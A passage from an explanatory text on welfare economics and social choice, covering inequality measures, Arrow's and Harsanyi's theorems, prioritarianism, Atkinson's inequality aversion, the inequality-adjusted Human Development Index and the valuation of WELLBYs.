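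The table shows how each group's answers differed from those of the group that saw only the graphs, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and political views.

| Measure shown | Perceived inequality (0–10) | Perceived fairness (0–10) | Chosen tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | −0.35 | +0.28 | +0.8 points |
| Top 10 per cent's share | +0.26 | −0.31 | +4.3 points |
| Bottom 40 per cent's share | +0.48 | −0.21 | +3.8 points |
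| Palma ratio | −0.11 | −0.03 | +2.3 points |

People who saw the top 10 per cent's share chose tax rates about 3.5 points higher than those who saw the Gini. Siniakova and colleagues estimate that a country's actual Gini would have to rise by 0.12 to 0.17, roughly the difference between the Netherlands and Argentina, to have the same effect.

The effect on taxes is the least certain result. Showing the top share, rather than no measure, could plausibly have raised the tax rate participants chose by anything from nearly nothing to 8.5 points. The effects on perceived inequality and fairness are estimated more precisely. Compared with seeing the graph without a number, participants rated it as more equal and fairer when it was shown with the Gini, and as less equal and less fair when it was shown with the top share.

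Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this. Nearly a third of those shown a measure could not say whether a large tax with equal payouts would raise or lower it, but getting this wrong was not consistently linked to the size of the effect. The Gini group reported less sadness and more happiness than the others. People may find it harder to get angry about a decimal between 0 and 1 than about the richest tenth of the population taking nearly half the money.

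The choice of measure affected experts less than the public. Among 255 academics and policy staff, those shown the Gini also judged inequality to be lower than those shown the top share did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on fairness or taxes. The experts also predicted the tax rates that the public would choose for the United States. They expected the gap between people shown the top share and people shown the Gini to be about three times as large as it was.

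Siniakova and colleagues also searched 39 newspapers and magazines in eight Western countries. Publications with more left-wing readers were more likely to report top shares, and those with more right-wing readers were more likely to report the Gini. A statistics office cannot stay neutral just by publishing the Gini, because people who saw it judged a country to be more equal than people who saw only the graph did.

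## Finding which rules for adding up are consistent

The Gini coefficient shows how incomes compare with each other, but not when a gain to A makes up for a loss to E. A social welfare function must specify this for every pair of states, and some rules that look fair give contradictory answers. Majority voting is one of them, though it ranks the two policies and Today consistently. If all five people vote for whichever option gives them more income, Transfer beats Growth by three votes to two and Today by three to one, and Growth beats Today by two to none. The majority therefore ranks Transfer first, Growth second and Today last.

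### Arrow's theorem

Voting breaks down if A, B and C have 30 thousand to share and must choose between three ways of dividing it.

| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Blue | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A and B prefer Red to Blue, A and C prefer Blue to Green, and B and C prefer Green to Red. Whichever division they pick, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Sen notes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that they are especially likely when people are dividing something and each wants the biggest share.

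Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any other way of combining people's rankings would avoid the problem. In the later version of his theorem, the rule has to meet four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a complete and consistent ranking for society.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
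- Independence: how the rule ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four if there are at least three options and at least two people (but not infinitely many).

A case with only two people, A and E, shows why. Suppose A ranks Transfer first, then Growth, then Today, while E ranks Growth first, then Today, then Transfer. Suppose also that the rule follows A's preference and ranks Transfer above Growth. Both people prefer Growth to Today, so the rule must rank Growth above Today and, to be consistent, Transfer above Today. But E prefers Today to Transfer. By independence, the rule's ranking of Transfer and Today can depend only on how A and E rank those two options, so it must follow A's preference whenever A prefers Transfer to Today and E prefers the reverse. Similar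 steps with other rankings extend this result to every pair of options, which makes A a dictator. If the rule follows E's preference between Transfer and Growth instead, E becomes the dictator. Ranking Transfer and Growth as tied doesn't help, because Transfer would still have to rank above Today, and A's preference would again override E's.

Critics reject independence more often than any other condition. Arrow defended it by imagining that a losing candidate dies, which surely should not change the winner. But it can under Borda's method, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. In Arrow's example, two voters rank four candidates X, Y, Z, W and a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. With four points for first place and one for last, X beats Z by 10 points to 8. If Y drops out and first place is worth three points, X and Z tie on 7, although all three voters ranked Y below X.

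Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, nevertheless considers independence an unfortunate idea and doesn't find the theorem a disturbing paradox. There is a good reason to use the extra options, because Borda's points, which depend on them, are a sensible guess at the strength of people's preferences when only rankings are available, according to Roberts (2006) in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Equivalent income also escapes the theorem by dropping independence, since it depends on how A would value a life with a good back, even when no policy on offer would provide one.

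### What richer information allows

Sen traced the impossibility to a lack of information. Suppose A is the poorest of three people. One proposal takes 6 thousand from A and gives B and C 3 thousand each, and another takes 6 thousand from C and gives A and B 3 thousand each. Each proposal has two people in favour and one against. A rule that uses only rankings cannot take into account that the first proposal takes from the poorest person. The rule can't use incomes directly either, because Arrow's conditions together force it to depend only on who prefers what.

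Knowing how strong each person's preferences are does not help if nobody can compare those strengths between people. When a rule ranks two options, it uses two numbers for each person. Changing that person's zero and unit can turn those numbers into any other two in the same order, so they contain no more usable information than a ranking.

Comparisons between people do help. The table shows the main rules that each kind of comparison allows, following Blackorby and Bossert, and *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016).

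| What one can compare between people | Example | Main rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A prefers Transfer to Growth | Dictatorship only |
| Levels | A is worse off than E | Maximin, which ranks states by the worst-off person |
| Gains and losses | Transfer helps A more than it harms E | The utilitarian sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Both of the above | Maximin or the sum |
| Ratios of levels | E is twice as well off as A | Also sums of powers, such as square roots |

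Adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing is a form of prioritarianism, because a gain adds more to the sum when it goes to someone worse off. The method requires a scale with a fixed zero. Suppose A and E have wellbeing of 0 and 16 in one state and 4 and 9 in another. The square roots add up to 4 in the first state and 5 in the second, so the second ranks higher. If moving the scale's zero raises every number by 9, the sums become 8 and about 7.8, and the order reverses. Multiplying every original number by 4 would not change the order. A prioritarian of this kind therefore has to locate the neutral point even when comparing policies for a fixed population.

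The square root also causes problems for lives worse than neutral. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the natural extension takes the root of the distance below zero and makes it negative. But then a gain to someone at −100 counts for less than the same gain to someone at −1, which is the opposite of what prioritarians want.

If the wellbeing scale has no fixed zero or unit, even a government that compares both levels and gains cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. In Roberts's example, a government that judges wellbeing of 8 and 14 to be exactly as good as 10 and 10 must also judge 6 and 18 to be as good as 10 and 10.

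Some recent work questions the requirement behind these limits, that a ranking must stay the same when only the numbers on the scale change. Morreau and Weymark describe a government that prefers 40 and 70 to 50 and 50 because the total is larger. If everyone's wellbeing then halves, it might prefer 25 and 25 to 20 and 35, to protect the worst-off person. The standard framework forbids this switch, because halving the numbers could also mean that the same lives are being measured in bigger units. They propose recording the scale along with the numbers. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, applies the rule to levels of wellbeing themselves instead of numbers, and concludes that it is reasonable to reject the requirement. If so, the table shows which rules avoid depending on a particular unit or zero, but a government may still have good reasons to choose a rule that does depend on one.

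### Harsanyi's two arguments for the sum

Arrow's framework does not include risk. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi, in papers of 1953 and 1955, built a theory of social welfare on the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. For example, if C is indifferent between 40 thousand for certain and an even chance of 20 or 80 thousand, C's utility for 40 thousand is halfway between C's utilities for 20 and 80 thousand.

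One of Harsanyi's arguments is about an impartial observer. It has three steps:

1. A moral judgement is impartial, so it should match what you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes.
2. A rational person facing such a gamble maximises expected utility.
3. With a one-in-five chance of being each of A to E, expected utility is the average of their five utilities. For a fixed population, ranking states by the average is the same as ranking them by the sum.

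If everyone is indifferent between keeping their income and an even chance of halving or doubling it, the observer finds Growth and Transfer almost equally good. If people are more cautious, the observer chooses Transfer. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin instead.

The observer has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, can do without one until the end. It assumes that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory, and that society's ranking does too. It also assumes that if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better for society. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

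W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, but making them equal still requires an interpersonal comparison.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose A and B are ill and a dose of medicine is worth 1 unit of utility to either. The table gives their utilities (A's first) under three plans that depend on a coin toss.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| One dose, given to A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
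| One dose, given to the winner of the toss | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Two doses on heads, none on tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Tossing for one dose gives each of them a half chance of treatment, and so does the plan with two doses or none. Both people are therefore indifferent between these plans, and society must be too. Since society also maximises expected utility,

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

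which rearranges to

W(1, 1) − W(1, 0) = W(0, 1) − W(0, 0)

The left side is the value of treating B when A gets treatment, and the right side is its value when A does not. The two sides are equal, so B's gain counts the same however well off A is. Repeating this argument for other gains and other people gives the weighted sum.

### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of wellbeing. Suppose everyone is cautious about wellbeing, and is indifferent between a life at wellbeing 4 and an even chance of 0 or 16. The square root of wellbeing fits these choices, so it can serve as everyone's utility. Harsanyi's formula then adds up square roots and ranks two people at 4 and 9 above two at 0 and 16, as a prioritarian would, while a utilitarian adds up wellbeing itself and ranks them the other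 way round. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how to write a ranking in numbers. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it further.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by asking what it means to say that one gain in wellbeing is twice as large as another. Greaves argues that before decision theory, the word "wellbeing" did not refer to one exact quantity. Harsanyi proposed a way of making it exact and showed that utilitarianism follows if wellbeing is understood that way, so the remaining dispute is about how to use the word. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected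 utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he does not think their proposal is a sufficient answer.

Greaves's reply works well against someone who merely insists that wellbeing must be something else. It is less useful to a government that already has another scale, such as the spacing of satisfaction scores that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured without using gambles. If that spacing differs from the one that people's choices under risk imply, Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding up satisfaction scores.

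### Tossing a coin for the dose

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. If there is one dose and A and B have equal claims to it, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to A. But Harsanyi's sum is 1 whoever gets the dose, so the toss also has an expected value of 1, and under his rule society has no reason to prefer it.

A defender of Harsanyi can say that the toss is useful because it prevents favouritism, or that losing a fair draw is better for B than being passed over. On the second reply, the table leaves out part of the outcome for B, so the example does not count against the theorem. Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks B is owed a chance whether or not it affects B's wellbeing.

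Anyone who cares about equality must also decide whether to compare people's prospects or their final outcomes. Tossing a coin for one dose gives A and B equal prospects, but one always ends up treated and the other not. The plan with two doses or none also gives them equal prospects, and they always end up equal. The two plans are therefore equally good in terms of equality of prospects, and both are better than simply giving the dose to A. In terms of equality of final outcomes, the plan with two doses or none is best, and tossing a coin for one dose is no better than giving it to A.

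Both approaches have a problem. Once the coin lands on heads, B no longer has any chance, so somebody who cares only about prospects from now on has a reason to toss again. Somebody who cares about final equality may reject what everyone wants. If the chance of two doses falls slightly below a half, A and B would both rather toss for one dose, but somebody with a strong enough preference for equal outcomes would still choose the gamble on two.

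Overriding people's unanimous preference between gambles is sometimes reasonable. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people are the authority on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. If A and E both want to bet on the weather because each is sure of winning, at least one of them is wrong. This argument does not apply to the dose, because A and B agree about the odds.

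### The Pareto argument for counting only wellbeing

When no risk is involved, it seems harder to reject an improvement for everyone. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that any measure that always favours such improvements must depend on individual wellbeing alone, a view called welfarism. Suppose a measure ranks keeping a promise above breaking it, although everyone is equally well off either way. Now give everyone slightly more money if the promise is broken. If the measure responds smoothly to money, a small enough sum will not change the ranking, so the measure will still favour keeping the promise, although everyone would be better off if it were broken.

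Blackorby and Bossert derive welfarism without assuming smoothness. They require that two states are equally good whenever everybody is equally well off in both, and combine this with versions of Arrow's independence and unrestricted domain. They support the requirement by citing the philosopher Robert Goodin's suggestion that a change can make society better only if it is better for somebody. Without this principle, a government might make empty gestures that help nobody and harm some people.

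Welfarism still leaves open what wellbeing consists of and how much extra weight the worst off get. A rule can avoid Kaplow and Shavell's argument by giving up smoothness and using promises only to break ties, but then keeping a promise could never outweigh giving everyone even a penny. Roberts shows that even without the Pareto principle, a rule cannot combine wellbeing with other information unless levels of wellbeing are comparable between people.

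### The liberal paradox

Sen's own challenge to the Pareto principle, published in 1970, is about personal freedom. His example involves two people, C and D, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. C is a prude who would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than expose D to it. D would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making C read it even more. If each person decides what they read themselves, then nobody reading it ranks above C reading it, and D reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer C reading it to D reading it, so the Pareto principle puts those two options in that order, and the ranking is circular.

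Interpersonal comparisons, which solved Arrow's problem, do not solve this one. Sen points out that C's claim to choose C's own books does not depend on whether C's feelings are stronger than D's. He proposes letting freedom and unanimous desire limit each other, with priorities that take account of people's political values. For example, D might want C to read the book but think that this wish should not count. The formal theory does not distinguish a dislike of factory smoke from a dislike of other people's religion, as Arrow had already observed, so deciding which preferences count is a value judgement.

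The paradox is weaker if the Pareto principle applies to wellbeing instead of preferences. If C merely disapproves of D reading the book and isn't harmed by it, then moving the book from D to C may not make C better off. But if the thought of D reading it makes C miserable, the conflict remains, and a measure based only on wellbeing has to count that misery.

Nozick's answer was to keep rights out of the ranking. On his view, rights limit what anyone may do, and society can rank only the options that remain. C and D each decide what to read, even if someone else's choices would produce a higher total. This also protects what Sen calls the process aspect of liberty, which is being the one who chooses. An official who always picked the book C would have picked would leave C with the same book, but C would not have chosen it.

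Limits of this kind are hard to justify in emergencies, when breaking a minor right might save many lives. People also disagree about which rights exist. Nozick thought that taxing people to redistribute income violates their rights. If E has such a right to the 100 thousand, Transfer is ruled out whatever the value of W. If rights protect only people's bodies, beliefs and private lives, both policies are allowed, and the government still has to decide how much more a gain to A should count than a gain to E.

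## Deciding how much extra weight the worse off receive

People who want A's gains to count for more than E's can give two reasons. Money probably does less for E, who can already afford any doctor, than for A, who might spend an extra thousand on back treatment. Some people also think that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone with a worse life, even if it is no larger than another person's gain would be.

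Thomas Nagel described a family in which these reasons support different choices. One child is healthy and happy, and the other has a painful handicap. The parents can move to a city where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city, so parents who wanted only the largest gain would choose the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who was worse off, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) draws a parallel between the two reasons: just as extra money benefits people less the richer they are, extra benefits matter less the better off they are.

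### Priority for the worse off

Utilitarians accept only the reason about money. They hold that suffering is equally bad whoever suffers, and they can cite Harsanyi's theorems in support of adding up wellbeing without extra weights. In practice they still usually favour the poor, because people who are badly off tend to be easier to help. But if a disability meant that B would get half as much wellbeing as D from the next thousand, a utilitarian government would give it to D, although B already has the harder life. Utilitarians can reply that giving the money to B would produce less wellbeing in total.

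Prioritarians would give B's gain extra weight because B's life is going badly, whether or not anyone else's is going better. They need not object to the gap between B and D. Parfit compares B to a climber at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, whom Fleurbaey names as the most prominent advocate of using social welfare functions in policy analysis, favours a prioritarian one.

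In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) tries to answer an objection to prioritarianism based on risk. Suppose one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, has a wellbeing of 10 and the other has 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse off. You can give 10 points to the man at 10 or 11 points to the man at 80. Giving the 11 points provides each man with a larger expected gain, 5.5 points instead of 5, yet a prioritarian would give the 10. Parfit replies that one of them really is at 10, and that not knowing which one is no reason to neglect him.

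That reply is less convincing if Tom and Ted are either both at 10 or both at 80, because then neither gains at the other's expense. Parfit accepts that prioritarians would again help them if they are at 10. He argues that egalitarians should agree, since two people at 10 would probably be worse off than most of the population. If he is right, the difficulty remains, but it is no reason to prefer equality to priority.

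The priority view also leaves open whether "worse off" means now or over a whole life. Parfit imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and giving the poor seaside holidays. Everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that much relief. The patients may have the more urgent need even though their lives as a whole are better. Someone who puts urgent needs first would fund the treatment, and someone who compares whole lives would fund the holidays.

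### Equality and levelling down

Some egalitarians believe it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Parfit tests this belief with a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. The unequal world has the higher average, and its inequality cannot cause envy or conflict because neither half knows the other exists. Anyone who still prefers the equal world may think inequality is bad in itself. But a prioritarian could also prefer the equal world, because a gain of 40 for people at 100 may matter more than a loss of 60 for people at 200.

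The best-known argument against this kind of egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. If some people can see and others are blind, blinding those who can see would remove the inequality. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that this would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help nobody.

Egalitarians usually reply that they also value wellbeing, so they would never recommend blinding anyone. Parfit answers that the objection is to the claim that universal blindness would be better in any way at all. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection by rejecting the assumption that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Many people would think it bad if the wicked lived better than the saintly, for example, even if changing this benefited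 no one. Parfit accepts that such cases are possible, but one can believe in deserved punishment and still see nothing good in everyone going blind. Parfit considers the objection strong but not decisive.

Other egalitarians avoid the objection by treating inequality as unjust only when someone is responsible for it. Parfit shows a problem with this view by imagining that we are about to share out some goods equally when the wind scatters them unevenly. If only unfair treatment is wrong, we may have no reason to collect the goods and share them equally. By the same reasoning, a government would not have to help people born with poor health.

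### Putting the worst off first

Rawls gave the worst off more weight than most prioritarians do. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing even the odds of ending up in each position. He thought that, with their whole lives at stake and no odds to go on, they would make the worst position as good as possible. This rule, called maximin, ranks Transfer above Growth because A has 18 thousand under Transfer and only 10 thousand under Growth.

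Maximin ranks Growth and Today equally, since A has 10 in both. Its lexical form, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. B and C have the same incomes in both states and D has more under Growth, so leximin ranks Growth above Today.

Under both rules, a tiny gain to the worst off can justify huge losses to everyone else. Maximin would rank giving all five people 10.1 thousand above Today, although A would gain only a hundred and the other four would lose 149.6 thousand between them. A hospital following either rule would face the same problem with a patient so ill that each further treatment cost more and helped less. Rawls meant his principle for basic institutions, such as property law, and not for every decision. He also set aside the hardest medical cases by assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range. That makes the extreme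 results less likely, but a government choosing between two budgets cannot leave its sickest citizens out of the comparison.

### Giving everyone enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether each person has enough. If D and E both live well, it is hard to say why anyone should worry that E has more. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, makes a similar point against the priority view by imagining someone handing out fine wine in Beverly Hills. The priority view would give the merely rich some priority over the super-rich, which Crisp finds absurd. He would give priority only to people who are badly off enough to deserve compassion.

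Any such threshold looks arbitrary, and moving it can change which policies pass, as it did with the income floors of 15 and 19 thousand. A threshold can also distort policy. If a government judges policies by how many people they leave below 21 thousand, raising B's income from 20 to 21 thousand counts as a success, but doubling A's to 20 thousand does not. Crisp avoids this by giving more weight to people further below the threshold.

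He still gives people below the line absolute priority over those above it, except where the benefits are trivial. A moderate gain just below the line therefore outweighs any number of large gains just above it. Defenders can point out that societies often use slightly arbitrary lines, such as the age of adulthood, but few of those lines matter as much. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, rejects replacing equality with sufficiency or compassion, and denies that priority can replace it either.

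### Multiplying wellbeing

The mathematician John Nash suggested that two people striking a bargain should maximise the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. Applied to a whole society, the rule ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's wellbeing. It favours a more equal split of the same total, since 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 1. It also doesn't require comparing the units on different people's scales, because multiplying one person's scores by ten would make every product ten times as large and leave the ranking unchanged.

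The rule does need a zero point for each person, and where it is set can change the result. Multiplying the five incomes in thousands gives 42.0 million for both Growth and Transfer. If we count only income above a subsistence level of 5 thousand, the products are 11.4 million for Growth and 16.6 million for Transfer. Anyone exactly at zero makes the whole product zero, however well the others are doing, so bottomless claims return. The problem is worse if two people are below zero, because their negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A defender can set the zero so low that nobody reaches it, but then has to justify that choice.

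### Turning priority into a number

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson published a way of expressing how much extra weight the worse off should get. It uses the equally distributed equivalent, the income which, if everyone had it, would be judged as good as the actual unequal incomes:

equally distributed equivalent = (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

Here x is each person's income and ε is inequality aversion. When ε is 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean. When ε is 1, it would involve dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. This is the fifth root of the product of the five incomes, and it ranks states exactly as the product rule does. When ε is 2, the formula averages 1/x and takes the reciprocal of that average. For Growth, the average of 1/x is 0.0421, and 1 ÷ 0.0421 is 23.8. As ε rises without limit, the result approaches the lowest income, which is the figure maximin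 compares.

| ε | Today | Growth | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean income) | 40 | 50 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 35.6 |
| 1 | 29.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
| No limit (maximin) | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Growth is better if ε is below about 1, and Transfer is better if it is higher. Two ministers who agree on every income can therefore choose different policies if one uses an ε of 0.5 and the other uses an ε of 2.

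When ε is 0.5, an extra pound for A, who has 10 thousand today, counts about 3 times as much as one for E, who has 100 thousand. It counts 10 times as much when ε is 1, and 100 times as much when ε is 2.

Because this ε applies to income, it combines both reasons for favouring the poor. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to anyone's wellbeing, a utilitarian already uses an ε of 1, which is why Growth and Transfer tied on average life evaluation. Giving even slightly more weight to people with worse lives then makes Transfer the better choice.

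The same formula gives a measure of inequality, the Atkinson index:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent ÷ mean income)

With ε at 1, Today's Atkinson index is 1 − 29.9 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Someone with that ε would give up a quarter of all income if the rest could be shared equally. Northland has the same mean and Gini coefficient, but its Atkinson index is 0.43 because its poorest person has only 2 thousand, and the Atkinson index gives so low an income more weight than the Gini does.

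Sen proposed a welfare index that multiplies mean income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. It gives 27.4 for Transfer, 26.8 for Growth and 24.0 for Today. For five people, the index is the same as giving the poorest person's income a weight of 9, the next 7, then 5, 3 and 1, and dividing the total by 25. Because every weight is positive, destroying E's income always lowers Sen's index, though it can improve the Gini. But the weights depend only on rank, so A's income gets 9 times the weight of E's whether E has 20 times as much or twice as much.

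### The inequality-adjusted Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses Atkinson's method, with ε set to 1, to adjust the Human Development Index. It multiplies a country's score for each of life expectancy, schooling and income by 1 minus the Atkinson index for that dimension, and takes the geometric mean of the three results.

Romania's ordinary score is 0.845 in UNDP's *Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index* (2025), which uses data for 2023. Its Atkinson index is 4.9 per cent for life expectancy, 3.7 per cent for schooling and 20.9 per cent for income. The three adjusted scores are 0.818, 0.746 and 0.714. Their geometric mean is 0.758, which is 10.3 per cent lower than Romania's ordinary score, mostly because of unequal incomes. The adjustment can also separate countries that tie. Norway and Switzerland both score 0.970 before it, but Norway scores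 0.909 after it and Switzerland 0.894, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

Countries can raise the adjusted score without raising any average. A country with an ordinary score of 0.75 would add 0.0075 to its adjusted score by cutting its loss from 20 to 19 per cent. By comparison, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's ordinary index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, down from about 0.005 a year before 2020.

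When ε is 1, a single person with no education would reduce the geometric mean of schooling to zero. UNDP therefore adds a year to everyone's schooling before it calculates inequality. A lower ε would also have avoided the problem, but inequality in schooling would then have counted for less.

### Trying to measure ε

The economist Arthur Okun described redistribution as carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak before the transfer was no longer worth making. Suppose someone takes a dollar from a person with $5,000 and gives what is left to a person with $1,000. With ε at 1, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 20 cents arrive. At 0.5, about 45 cents must arrive, and at 2, only 4 cents.

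In *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek collected 435 estimates of ε from 24 studies. Most estimates based on whole tax systems or income distributions are between 1 and 2. Estimates based on direct transfers, where it is clear who pays, are usually below 1. Very few estimates of any kind are above 3.

Researchers infer ε from tax schedules in two main ways. Some assume that the schedule imposes an equal sacrifice of wellbeing on every taxpayer. If everyone pays the same percentage, this implies an ε of 1, and a more progressive schedule implies a higher one. Others assume that the government has chosen the best possible schedule, given that higher taxes discourage work, and calculate which ε would make it the best. Both methods treat existing law as a guide to what people think is right. Del Campo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption", and lobbying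 may shape a tax schedule as much as anyone's ethical views do.

Estimates of ε based on foreign aid are lower. Del Campo and colleagues found reports that an average of 79 per cent of the money was lost on the way, and they estimated ε at between 0.52 and 0.74 for individual donor countries. These estimates may be too low, because a donor who gives although 89 per cent is lost might also have given if 95 per cent were lost. The loss a donor accepts may therefore give only a lower bound on its ε.

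Survey estimates of ε can differ widely even when the same people answer. For *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007), Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked a representative sample of Finns about taxing high earners to help people on low incomes, with part of the money lost in the transfer. Most opposed the tax even when the loss was small enough that anyone with an ε above 0.5 should have supported it. The survey also asked people to choose between two outcomes of wage negotiations, one more equal and the other with a higher average wage. Most chose the more equal outcome even when its average was so much lower that only someone with an ε above 3 should have done so.

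Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, discuss possible reasons. The Finns may have favoured whichever distribution the question presented as the starting point, thought that taxes take away what people have earned by effort, or distrusted the government. None of these reasons concerns how much a gain to a poorer person should count.

Other researchers have put people behind a veil of ignorance in the laboratory. In one set of experiments, groups discussed four principles before choosing one, and 25 of 27 groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed floor. Rawls had expected people to maximise the lowest income, and Harsanyi the average. In a later experiment with 92 students in China, the median ε was 1.16 when students divided money without knowing which share would be theirs. The equivalent figure was 1.04 when they took the same kind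 of risk with only their own money. Choices behind the veil may therefore mostly reflect how cautious people are. In other studies, students also gave different answers as outside observers than behind the veil.

### Whether the majority should decide

Many people reject the assumptions behind ε. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students to compare two societies, one with incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 and the other with incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. The only difference is that one unit has moved from the middle person to a poorer one, so the second society is better under any positive ε. Only 47 per cent of answers to questions like this agreed with that ranking. Some students may have felt that the transfer harmed the poorest person by widening the gap between that person and the second poorest.

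The formula also doesn't account for how people came by their incomes. In an experiment by Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, participants could redistribute $6 between two workers. When one worker had received all the money by luck, about 80 per cent of Norwegians and 55 per cent of Americans split it equally. When the more productive worker had received it all, only 35 per cent of Norwegians did. A single ε cannot represent both choices, because the incomes are the same in both cases.

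Schokkaert and Tarroux argue that moral philosophers should take public opinion into account, since the intuitions of well-paid professors may be biased too, though they do not think a principle becomes right because most people accept it. A government also needs public support to redistribute anything, which is a good reason to let voters choose between Growth and Transfer. But their choice would not give the government a value of ε for its next decision. The Finnish majority would have implied a value below 0.5 or above 3, depending on the question.

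Fleurbaey recommends calculating the equally distributed equivalent for a range of values instead of one. For the five people, the ranking of Transfer and Growth changes at about 1, which also roughly separates the estimates based on tax systems from those based on direct transfers. Voters who think of Transfer as part of a tax system may therefore support it, while those who think of it as taking 24 thousand from E may prefer Growth.

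## Using a welfare measure to choose policies

Suppose a council can spend £1 million on a programme for 400 lonely people, and expects it to raise each person's life satisfaction by half a point for a year. The programme would produce 400 × 0.5 = 200 WELLBYs, at £5,000 each. The council can compare this with other options whose cost per WELLBY is known, such as therapy. To compare it with a bypass or a tax cut, the council also has to put a money value on a WELLBY.

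### The price of a point of satisfaction

The British Treasury's figure is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At those prices, the programme's benefits are worth £2.6 million, or £2 million at the bottom of the range, so it passes in both cases if its cost is in the same prices.

In *Wellbeing discussion paper*, MacLennan and Stead (2021) explain that the official figure is the midpoint between a low and a high value. The low value starts from the £70,158 that the government already assigned to a year of life in full health. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and MacLennan and Stead assume that a life at 1 is no better than death. A healthy year is then worth 7 points, so each point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or about £10,000. The high value comes from an experiment in which 282 people in Britain each made ten choices that revealed how they would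 trade income against satisfaction. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, the choices imply a value of about £16,000 a point.

The low value of £10,000 depends on the neutral point, which MacLennan and Stead set at 1. A small British survey put the neutral point at about 2, which would raise the value to £11,700, and a neutral point of 5 would raise it to £23,400. MacLennan and Stead chose 1 because far more people score 2 or below than take their own lives, but they call the evidence limited.

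A larger dispute is over whether to value a WELLBY using evidence from lottery winners. The Swedish lottery study found that large prizes raise life satisfaction only modestly, so raising it by one point would take a lot of money. On that evidence, a WELLBY is worth around £80,000 and the council's programme is worth £16 million. MacLennan and Stead rejected the £80,000 figure partly because it would make one point of satisfaction worth more than a year of healthy life. They also argue that the Treasury wants to know what people would give up now, not how a windfall affects them years later. Yet they accept that people predict their own happiness badly, which is a reason to trust the lottery evidence more. The £13,000 figure therefore depends a good deal on the decision to stay consistent with existing health values, and if those values are too low, the figure is too low as well.

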